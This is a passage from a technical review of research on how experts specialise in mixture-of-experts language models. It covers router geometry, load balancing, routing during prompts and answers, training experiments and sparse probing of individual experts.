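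It also concerns only scores, and because selection has a sharp cutoff, small differences in scores can still change which experts are selected, especially in the lower places. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, kept only the 1,200 main directions of the hidden states at the tenth layer, and checked whether the selected experts changed. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of the tokens.

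### Sufficient but not necessary

The paper's abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use. Apart from the cutoff, the mathematics supports "sufficient", but similarity isn't necessary, because two tokens with very different hidden states can still have similar scores. In the three-number example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are far apart but get exactly the same scores, because neither expert's score depends on the third number.

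The paper's plots show the same thing in trained models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took pairs of tokens from 16 sequences of web text and, for the middle layer of five models, plotted the distance between each pair's hidden states against the distance between its scores. The points form a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states have similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states have scores that range from similar to very different. The paper describes this pattern accurately, so the only problem is the word "necessary".

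Ye and colleagues explain where the triangle comes from. They split each hidden state into a "router-visible" part, which affects the router's scores, and a "router-blind" part at right angles to it, which does not. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 entries and each layer has 32 experts, so the scores can depend on at most 32 independent directions. Changes in the other 2,848 do not affect the scores. The split also suggests how to repair the claim. Hidden states with similar scores must have similar router-visible parts, except in directions to which the router responds very weakly, but the full hidden states can be far apart.

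The triangle also appears for whole texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematical text, averaging the hidden states of each sequence and counting how often it used each expert. Similar sequences used similar experts in all five models, and pairs from the same dataset had more similar hidden states than pairs from different datasets. Together, these findings suggest a simple explanation for the subject preferences that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE. In some of the models, though, dissimilar sequences sometimes used similar experts too, so a model may use the same experts for law and biology without representing the two subjects in the same way.

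### What load balancing makes the router ignore

Hidden states in the same layer often have a large part in common. Suppose that the hidden state of token t is

xₜ = μ + dₜ

where μ is the part that all tokens share and dₜ is the part specific to token t, with the dₜ averaging to zero. The token's scores are then

sₜ = Wμ + Wdₜ

The first term is the same for every token, so if it favours expert 1, it does so across the whole text. Load balancing penalises this imbalance.

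Proposition 2 works out the consequence for a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even split. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. An expert's probability is then about 1/N, plus 1/N times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score of all the experts. Averaging over tokens removes the dₜ terms and leaves

average probability of expert i ≈ 1/N + (1/N) [(Wμ)ᵢ − average entry of Wμ]

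With four experts and Wμ = (0.4, 0, 0, −0.4), the average probabilities are about 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. They can all be 0.25 only if the four entries of Wμ are equal. In that case, μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights, so routing depends only on what distinguishes one token from another. If all the text in a small batch is about chemistry, μ may include the chemistry, which could explain why enforcing balance over small batches reduces specialisation in training experiments.

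The derivation assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance load. In real models the router must also help predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which they say was trained with a balancing penalty. Its tokens' hidden states become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs don't show a matching increase in similarity. The router also responds less to the main shared direction than to the next ones. They did not see this pattern in Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses adjustable biases for load balancing.

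The comparison is hard to interpret, however, because Trinity-Mini-Base was also trained with a different optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the procedure that updates the parameters during training. The model's hidden states also do not grow more alike with depth, so its router has less of a shared direction to suppress. The optimiser itself may matter, since *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, reports that Muon keeps expert use more even during training. The paper also finds that balance before training depends on how diverse the hidden states are, since even a random router spreads tokens well if they differ enough.

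Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting point on about 50 billion tokens each, one with a balancing penalty and the other with biases. They measured the cosine similarity between the rows of each router, which is 1 for rows pointing in the same direction and 0 for rows at right angles.

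| Layer | With the penalty | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The balancing penalty made the router's rows nearly three times more similar. Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to how training updates the router. In ordinary training, a token changes only the rows of the experts that process it. The penalty depends on every expert's probability, so it makes each token change every row, in the direction of that token's hidden state. If the hidden states share a component μ, all the rows can gain some of it.

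This fits Proposition 2, which requires only that every row respond equally to μ. The rows can all respond weakly, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest for gpt-oss-20b, or all strongly, as one would expect if they had absorbed the same component. Biases reduce the need for equal responses, since they can cancel the fixed preference Wμ without any change to W. The model with the balancing penalty also had a penalty on large router scores, which may have contributed to the difference.

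### Scrambled text

Proposition 1 also suggests that the router's probabilities may be more even on text unlike the training data. Training makes the router respond mainly to directions in which ordinary hidden states vary. If unusual text produces hidden states that vary in other directions, the experts' scores should differ less.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this by reversing or shuffling the tokens of 16 sequences of web text. They measured confidence as the highest probability that the softmax over all experts gives for each token, averaged over the sequence. Confidence was lower for the scrambled sequences than for the originals. For the reversed text, they also confirmed that the router was less aligned with the hidden states. In the earlier example with the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, halving the scores likewise lowers the top probability from 0.64 to about 0.46.

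Low router confidence might therefore help flag unusual input. But shuffled text is an extreme case, and confidence might not fall for fluent text with unusual content, such as many jailbreaks.

### Different solutions to the same problem

If subject matter determined routing, two correct solutions to the same mathematics problem should use largely the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 questions from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) through three sparse models and measured which experts they used. For each solution and layer, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, as in the committee study.

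Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions by one model to different questions. Repeated solutions by one model to the same question overlapped much more. The pattern was the same in every layer.

The way a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves. This is plausible because models differ in vocabulary, notation, layout and length, as well as in how they approach a problem, and all of these change the tokens the router receives. The choice of questions also limits what one can conclude about subjects. All 30 are competition mathematics, so the experiment could find no difference between individual questions even if mathematics as a whole had its own experts.

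Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 share three quarters of their members, so 60% is not a low overlap. The study changed only one factor at a time, so it doesn't show whether the question still matters when the model changes too. That would require comparing different models on different questions. An overlap of about 60% there would mean the question makes no further difference, while 45% would mean it matters a good deal.

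### Routing for the prompt and routing for the answer

A language model processes the whole prompt first and then generates its answer token by token. Many routing studies record only the first phase. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that this can be misleading, because in their experiments expert use during the prompt did not predict expert use during the answer.

In one experiment, Ling-mini, a sparse chat model, received three pairs of prompts. The first pair asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style. The second asked about the same concept, once in plain language and once in mathematical language. The third asked the model to solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, in different languages. The model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts in each pair. While it generated the answers, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged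 sharply for others.

Such cases are especially hard to predict. Changing "in plain language" to "in mathematical language" affects nearly every sentence of the answer, but it replaces so little of the prompt that an average over the prompt's tokens will hardly change. Across a wider range of requests, prompts are quite informative. *ELDR* (2026) describes a system that assigns requests to machines according to the experts they are likely to need. It was tested on requests from various tasks and languages, with 1,000 requests for each combination of model and workload. Expert use during the prompt correlated strongly with expert use during the answer in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and substantially in gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers paired prompts at random with answers to other requests, the average correlation was only 0.18, so experts that are used heavily for every kind of text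 can't account for most of the relationship.

The two results are compatible. A request written in Chinese or asking for code will probably lead to an answer full of Chinese or code, and the prompt already uses many of the relevant experts. The prompt is much less informative about differences that appear only in the answer. The value of predicting expert use also depends on the application. *MELINOE* (2026) reports that, because routing is noisy, prediction often helps only marginally in systems that load experts into memory before the model needs them. It proposes first fine-tuning the model so that each prompt uses its experts more consistently.

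Routing can also change with what the model writes, even when the question stays the same. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (2026) compares expert use when models give factual answers and when they give non-factual ones, which the researchers produced by biasing the models towards falsehood. Expert use in the higher layers differed between the two in every sparse model they examined. Routing over a harmful request and routing while the model writes its refusal therefore need to be measured separately.

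### Unrelated prompts, the same late experts

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon. While the model processed these texts, its last layers used almost exactly the same experts for both, at nearly the same frequencies. Once the model began to answer the exam question, its expert use moved away from that of the Wimbledon passage.

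To see how general this was, they ran a single hand-written paragraph through the model and found the 12 experts, out of 32, that each late layer used most. When they removed the other 20 from up to two final layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10% for each of four topics. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A 10% rise from 2.0 to 2.2, for example, means that the typical probability falls from about 0.14 to 0.11. When the text also included answers, the loss rose substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them. Testing only prompts would therefore wrongly suggest that the model could do without the removed experts.

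Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the late layers prepare the model's output and that gpt-oss-20b begins its output almost the same way each time. In their examples, the model starts reasoning with "We need to summarize the text" for one prompt and "We need to interpret the problem" for another. Similar upcoming words would require similar hidden states in the last layers, which would then be routed to the same experts.

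Two observations support the idea. Unrelated prompts shared fewer experts when the researchers removed the chat template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. They also found no comparable overlap in a version of ERNIE-4.5, a chat model that does not write out its reasoning first. But the explanation works best for the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. The expert frequencies were measured over all 2,500 tokens, and it is less clear why a token in the middle of the Wimbledon passage would already have a hidden state shaped by the first words of a reply. Another possible explanation is that the late layers do little on prompt tokens, because developers often train chat models to predict answers but not prompts. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

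The overlap doesn't arise in every model, but repetition can induce it. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick repeated each input up to 12 times, unrelated texts shared more and more experts, until they overlapped about as much as texts from the same field. Repetition strengthens the shared direction in the hidden states. This result shows that hidden-state geometry can override differences in subject, though few real prompts are this repetitive.

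### If hidden states carry meaning, routing can too

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which nobody has managed in dense models either. They add that it may be even harder, because tokens with different hidden states can use the same experts.

This is a good argument against expecting each subject to have its own expert, but a much weaker one against finding any meaning in routing, because the geometry may itself represent meaning. If a model places tokens about illness close together, a linear router will give them similar scores, and the routing will then reflect both geometry and meaning.

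Explaining the router's choice at one layer may be easier than explaining the hidden state, since most of the hidden state has no effect on the choice. Ye and colleagues support this with results from six models, including OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained probes (simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input) to predict the top-ranked expert at a layer from only the 2% of hidden-state entries with the largest typical values. The probes were about 30% to 80% accurate, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for a random 2% of entries. A few large entries therefore carry much of the information that determines the routing.

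Other probes suggest that the visible part carries less information about language, token identity and position than the blind part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing there depends on a token's function and not on its surface form. But in gpt-oss-20b the visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the blind part has 2,848, so the blind part should contain more information about almost anything. A comparison with random sets of 32 directions would have been fairer, but Ye and colleagues report none for these probes.

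Their evidence from whole paths is more persuasive. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine consecutive middle layers. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so an exact match is a strict criterion. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words that mean the same. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. The paths grouped tokens by meaning even though individual experts still handled unrelated tokens, as superposed specialisation would predict.

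To check where this structure came from, they clustered tokens separately by the visible part, the blind part and the full hidden state, and grouped tokens that stayed in the same cluster across the nine layers. They then drew ten tokens from each group and counted the distinct ones. Groups based on the visible part averaged 4.3, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full hidden state, where groups were mostly repetitions of a single token. An automated rater judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so the visible part differs in grouping different words with related functions rather than in being easier to interpret.

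A token's whole path is still hard to explain. The visible part at one layer predicted the top expert there with about 99% accuracy, but the top expert at the next layer with only about 35%. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert better, with 65% to 75% accuracy. Information that has no effect on routing at one layer can affect it at the next, after the experts and attention have changed the hidden state. Explaining the whole path therefore still requires understanding most of the hidden state, and to that extent Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are right.

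Comparisons between languages also connect routing with meaning. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that for languages the model does not understand, such as Bambara, it does not use experts similar to those it uses for its best languages. It is not obvious why understanding would matter if the router separated languages only by vocabulary and script. The researchers then changed the routing so that the model processed other languages with experts more like those it uses for English. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems in Bengali rose from 0.776 to 0.824, so the choice of experts affected performance.

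Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also call specialisation a property of the representation space and not of the routing architecture. Ahrac and colleagues give a reason to doubt such a clean division. When an expert processes a token in training, the same hidden state shapes both the expert's input weights and its row in the router, so over time both accumulate traces of the same tokens. Ahrac and colleagues found that in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a higher router score was associated with a stronger response from the expert's own neurons, though they measured this on the final tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, a narrow sample of text.

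They also tested whether the experts use the information the router responds to. In one layer of OLMoE at a time, they kept the selected experts and their weights fixed but removed the direction of each expert's router row from that expert's input. In 15 of the 16 layers, this increased the model's loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing other directions the same experts respond to. The router's directions therefore affect what the experts compute as well as which tokens they receive.

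## Training experiments: what makes experts specialise

Finished models such as OLMoE and Mixtral differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what makes experts specialise by comparing them. To test one factor, researchers have to train models that differ only in that factor. Training is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small, and some are not language models.

### Routing sparsity in toy models

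Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks small enough that they could follow every feature. The input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually absent (zero) and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Each expert compresses the list into a few numbers, its dimensions, and then uses them to approximate the original list. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important. The set-up extends Nelson Elhage and colleagues' 2022 study of dense toy models.

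Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. Here the researchers chose them, so they could measure superposition directly. An expert stores feature i as a direction wᵢ, and the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and j runs over all the features, including i. For three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension. Features at right angles would have a whole dimension each. A second measure, features per dimension, is 3/2 in this example, and any value above 1 indicates superposition. For a sparse model, the researchers average it over the experts according to how much the router uses them.

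In the main comparison, every model had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. Superposition was highest in the dense model, lower with four experts of five dimensions, and lower still with ten experts of two dimensions or 20 experts of one. This is because features can interfere only if they share an expert, whereas in a dense model any feature can interfere with any other.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction in superposition to routing sparsity, but A/N hardly varies among these three sparse models (0.25, 0.20 and 0.25). The models differ mainly in the number and size of their experts, so the comparison instead shows that dividing a network into more and smaller experts reduces superposition.

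Another experiment does vary A/N, from 1 down to 1/3, in models with two or three features and one active expert. In the dense models, a feature could be ignored, have its own dimension or share one, and a small change in its importance or in how rare the features were could switch it abruptly between these states. With two or three experts, these transitions became mostly gradual, and the experts generally had less superposition. But each extra expert also added dimensions for representing features. For example, a model with two features and two one-dimensional experts has one dimension per feature.

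The paper also uses "monosemantic" in a special sense, to mean a lack of superposition. Two features stored across two neurons at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles and do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Less superposition therefore doesn't guarantee that individual neurons are easier to interpret.

The reduction came with a loss of accuracy. At equal total size, the dense model reconstructed its input more accurately than any of the sparse ones, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. However, the dense model used all 20 dimensions on every input and the sparse ones used only four or five, so a comparison at equal computation would have made the sparse models look better.

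The router's starting weights strongly influenced specialisation. When Chaudhari and colleagues assigned random features to each expert at the start, each expert ended up cleanly representing only the most important of its assigned features. This may matter for language models because their routing settles early in training, so chance differences in the starting weights could have lasting effects.

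A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a language model. In this one, the features are independent, the network only has to copy its input, and there is no attention. Many of the experiments have just one active expert, while the models researchers usually study have between two and eight. The paper also proves that a sparse model could avoid superposition altogether if it had a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. But with 100 features, five of them present at a time, this would take about 75 million experts. Finding out whether sparser routing reduces superposition in practice requires measurements in full-size models, which Herbst and colleagues have tried to make with probes.

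### Balancing over small and large batches

The evidence about load balancing is better because the experiments used real language models. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of text over which training enforces balance. Each training step uses a global batch of hundreds of text sequences, split across chips into micro-batches of a few sequences each. Common training software calculated the balancing penalty for each micro-batch and averaged the results. A micro-batch often contains text from a single source.

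Suppose a layer has two experts, one of them active for each token, and there are two micro-batches, one of code and one of legal text. The router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the legal text to expert 2, each with probability 1. Within each micro-batch, one expert processes every token, so the sum Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, the highest possible value. Over both micro-batches together, each expert receives half the tokens with an average probability of 0.5, so the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the value for perfect balance. The same routing therefore gets the maximum penalty when the sum is calculated per micro-batch, but no extra penalty when it is calculated over both. This agrees with Proposition 2, that balancing discourages routing by what the whole batch has in common.

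Qiu and colleagues changed the calculation by having the chips share their counts of how often each expert was selected. They trained models with 64 or 160 routed experts per layer, four of them active, plus four shared experts. The table gives the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

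| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences in each balance calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

Experts clearly specialised by domain only with the larger batches. When balance had to hold within each micro-batch, the model used its experts almost equally on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three Chinese datasets, including law and literature, shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were also among the most used for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts.

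These results are still routing counts, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They show that small-batch balancing suppresses differences in routing between domains, but not whether those differences reflect meaning.

A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of how often each expert is used, which could have explained the better perplexity. To test this, the researchers took a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, and balanced over that. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the full global batch and 8.167 for an ordinary micro-batch, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text rather than its amount. Reducing the penalty to an eighth of its strength hardly helped (8.159). With adjustable biases for balancing, as DeepSeek uses, the larger batch lowered perplexity from 8.52 to 8.08, so the choice of batch matters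 for that method too.

The timing also matters. In one set of runs, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over two sequences throughout and 7.199 with balancing over 512. Switching from two to 512 after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, so the early constraint still made the final model worse, as one would expect if routing settles early.

Global balancing can leave experts unevenly loaded within a micro-batch, which made training the 43-billion-parameter model 5.8% slower. Adding a very weak balancing penalty within micro-batches reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

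Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why earlier studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found experts specialising by token but not by subject. This is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining those models with balancing over a different batch.

### Choosing experts for a token or for a whole text

A router can also choose experts once for a whole sequence, typically by pooling the tokens' hidden states. This should lead experts to specialise by topic, because averaging over a thousand tokens removes most of what distinguishes "the" from "of" and keeps what the tokens have in common.

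Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, compared routing per sequence with routing per token in small models, usually with four experts per layer. They trained on about 6 billion tokens at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which implies about 300 million parameters. With routing per sequence, experts had a weak preference for certain topics in MMLU. With routing per token, experts had no topic preference but differed between languages, probably because the tokeniser splits languages differently. They contrast the topic preference with the syntactic specialisation observed under per-token routing, but didn't test for syntax themselves.

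The preference for topics can arise without the router learning anything. A router frozen at its random starting weights produced assignments and performance similar to a trained router's. This fits the rule that similar hidden states get similar scores, which also holds for a random router.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, ask whether per-token routing could also separate tasks. In their model of language, a task consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. One task might have the template "★ is in ★" and the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain. Another might have "★ is spoken widely in ★" with English–Canada and Hindi–India. Their main theorem is that a one-layer model can have a separate expert for each task and send every token of a sentence to the expert for that sentence's task.

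The construction uses two attention heads, parallel units of the attention step. One head's output vector depends only on the template and the position in it, and the other's depends only on the subject, such as "Paris". The router uses only the first vector. The selected expert has one group of neurons that continues the template and another that looks up the fact. If a task has T templates of at most L words and fewer than F facts, its expert needs at most LT + F neurons. For example, five templates of ten words and fewer than 200 facts need at most 250 neurons.

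The proof seems to require that the wording reveal the task before the router selects an expert, but the paper's own example doesn't meet this condition. After "Paris is" or "English is", the two templates differ only in the subject, which the router ignores, so it has no basis yet for choosing an expert. Because the model's "task experts" respond to wording, they could look like syntactic experts in a routing count.

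Training may not find suitable parameters even where they exist. Nandakumar and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sentences built from 50 relations in a public knowledge base, with five templates and 200 pairs of names for each relation. In a run with 20 tasks and seven experts, ordinary training spread the tasks diffusely over the experts, and adding a load-balancing penalty did not change this. Clear task experts appeared only when the researchers assigned each task to an expert in advance and added the loss −log p, where p is the probability the router gives the assigned expert. Accuracy was about the same with all three methods.

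### Training with subject labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, also use labels, but only to reward the router for treating domains differently, not to assign experts to domains. For each domain in a batch, they average the router's probabilities over all the text with that label. They compare each pair of averages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this divergence, averaged over the pairs.

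Suppose there are two experts and two domains of equal size. If one domain's average routing probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the other's are 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.02 and the loss is 3.9. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 for one domain and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, the divergence is 0.37 and the loss falls to 1.0. Each expert averages 0.5 overall in both cases, so load balancing over the whole batch doesn't distinguish between them. The paper expresses the total variation in routing as the variation between domains plus the variation within them. Load balancing encourages a high total, and the new loss shifts more of that total to the variation between domains.

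Li and colleagues trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 40% were English, 40% Chinese and 20% mathematics. One version used these three sources as labels. In another, classifiers sorted the English and Chinese text into 24 topics each, giving 49 labels. The largest model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.59 to 36.34 with three labels and to 36.65 with 49. The researchers describe the extra computation as negligible.

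The improvement is small and uneven. With three labels, the score fell slightly on four of the seven benchmarks, and most of the overall gain came from two sets of school science questions. Most scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Still, there is no sign that forcing experts to separate domains harms the model at this scale. The result is weaker evidence about how experts specialise naturally, because the training objective rewards the separation. With three labels, the experts could meet that objective by separating Chinese from English, without any division by topic.

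### Routers that compare tokens with anchors

Some researchers have changed the architecture to make routing easier to read. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert an anchor, a learned vector, and score a token by the angle between its hidden state x and the anchor aᵢ:

sᵢ = τ cos(x, aᵢ)

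The number τ controls how sharply the router favours the best match. The models had four layers, 256 experts per layer and 295 million parameters in total, and were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The comparison models were identical except that they used ordinary linear routers.

The training schedule also varied between models. Some began with one active expert per token and others with two, and all later changed to four. The purity score in the table is the average similarity among an expert's 20 most typical tokens, as rated by a separate language model. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

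| Active experts at the start | Router | Perplexity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| 1 | Cosine | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| 2 | Linear | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| 2 | Cosine | 12.52 | 0.326 |

Switching the schedule changed purity by 0.036, while switching the type of router changed it by only 0.001. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe, not the router, drives the clustering of tokens. Their recipe also includes a balancing penalty that keeps each expert's share of the routing between a minimum and a maximum, but all four models had the same penalty, so the schedule is the only part of the recipe that the table tests. Compared with a linear router, cosine routing made the vocabulary of each expert's tokens about 10% more concentrated, and perplexity was slightly worse or slightly better depending on the schedule.

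Three large language models also rated how coherent each expert's tokens were, without being told which router had produced them. Their ratings did not differ significantly between routers. The raters classed 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, handling tokens such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and 18% to 37% as semantic. The rest were mixed. Experts were therefore more often syntactic than semantic, even in models designed for semantic routing.

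Ternovtsii and Bilak's main claim for cosine routing is that anyone can inspect why a token goes to a particular expert. This advantage is limited, because a linear router's score is also a cosine similarity, multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. Knowing that a token is close to an anchor also doesn't reveal what the anchor represents. In their example sentence, "film" goes to an expert whose typical tokens include "film" and "movie", but "1995" goes mainly to one with "Tri", "cost" and "red", and "positive" to one with "is", "Bell" and "Mah".

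### Experts with a single neuron

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the same two researchers simplify the experts themselves. Each expert is "rank-one", meaning it has one input direction and one output direction, so it is in effect a single neuron. The model has 8,192 of these experts in eight layers, but only 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the router.

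Each expert's output direction is fixed, so the researchers could find the words it makes more likely by multiplying its vector by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into word scores. One expert makes "before", "after" and "prior" more likely, and another does the same for London, Paris and Berlin. From the top ten words for each expert, the researchers classed about 15% of experts as clearly monosemantic. Another 8% turn one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% mostly act as catch-alls for very common tokens and tokeniser artefacts. The remaining 65% are moderately polysemantic. The design guarantees only that each expert has one output direction, which can still combine several concepts, so the abstract's phrase "monosemantic by construction" is too strong.

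The figure of 86% for experts that change with context also needs qualification, because it comes from one word, "bank", in one sentence about a river and one about finance. The remaining 14.3% overlap is one seventh, the Jaccard similarity of two sets of four experts with one in common, so three of the four experts changed.

There is stronger evidence that the clearly labelled experts do what their labels suggest. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Rewriting the geographic expert's output vector lowered that probability by 46% and did not affect predictions on unrelated prompts. But blocking an expert for numbers or for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

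In this design, using a cosine router may make the model somewhat worse, since perplexity was 33.9 with a cosine router and 32.8 with a linear one. The researchers limit their claims to this small scale and expect that larger experts could be more polysemantic. One reason to agree is that an ordinary expert with a thousand neurons is roughly equivalent to a thousand rank-one experts that the router can only select together.

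## Probing and labelling individual experts

Toy models gave some reason to expect cleaner neurons in sparse networks. Herbst and colleagues tested this on real language models in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They first compared single neurons in sparse and dense models, then described each expert's role in a few words. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX, rather than in subjects or particular tokens.

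### How sparse probing works

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to k neurons and varied k to find out how widely a concept is spread. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a neuron dedicated to the concept.

Suppose the concept is "this token is inside a code comment". The researcher collects tokens that are in comments and tokens that are not, and calculates each neuron's average activation on both groups. The neurons are then ranked by the size of the difference:

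aⱼ = |average of neuron j with the concept − average of neuron j without it|

| Neuron | Average in comments | Average elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With k = 1 the probe uses neuron 1, and with k = 2 it uses neurons 1 and 3. The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each selected neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability. The researcher trains it on some tokens and tests it on the rest.

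The usual measure of success is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are in comments, with recall, the share of comment tokens that the probe flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the test tokens are in comments, a probe that flags every token is uninformative but still has an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

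A low score at k = 1 doesn't prove that neurons are polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female footballer" with three monosemantic neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "footballer". The three together would identify the concept well, but no single one would. Larger models can also split a broad feature into finer ones. For example, a model might have separate neurons for capitals used in abbreviations, programming constants and shouting.

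### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six sparse and six dense models for 58 concepts. Sixteen were parts of speech, 12 were elements of LaTeX (such as subscripts and fractions), 20 were elements of program code (such as loops and comments), and 10 were simple properties of the text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without.

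They trained a separate probe for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the sparse ones, with k ranging from 1 to 64. Each expert's probe used only the tokens the router sent to that expert. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and one quarter for testing. For each concept and k, they reported the score of the best layer in a dense model and the best expert in a sparse one.

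They paired models with similar numbers of active parameters. In every pair, the sparse model had the higher average score, and the gap was largest at k = 1. The sparse models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while the dense models needed several. The advantage held for nearly every concept in all four categories, and the sparse models' scores varied less between concepts.

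Sparse models have more total parameters than dense models with the same number of active parameters, which could explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues therefore also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total size. OLMoE scored clearly higher, even though OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

Scores also rose as A/N fell. Mixtral, with an A/N of 0.25, scored lower than the sparser models but higher than Pythia-12B, the dense model it was paired with. Herbst and colleagues infer that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

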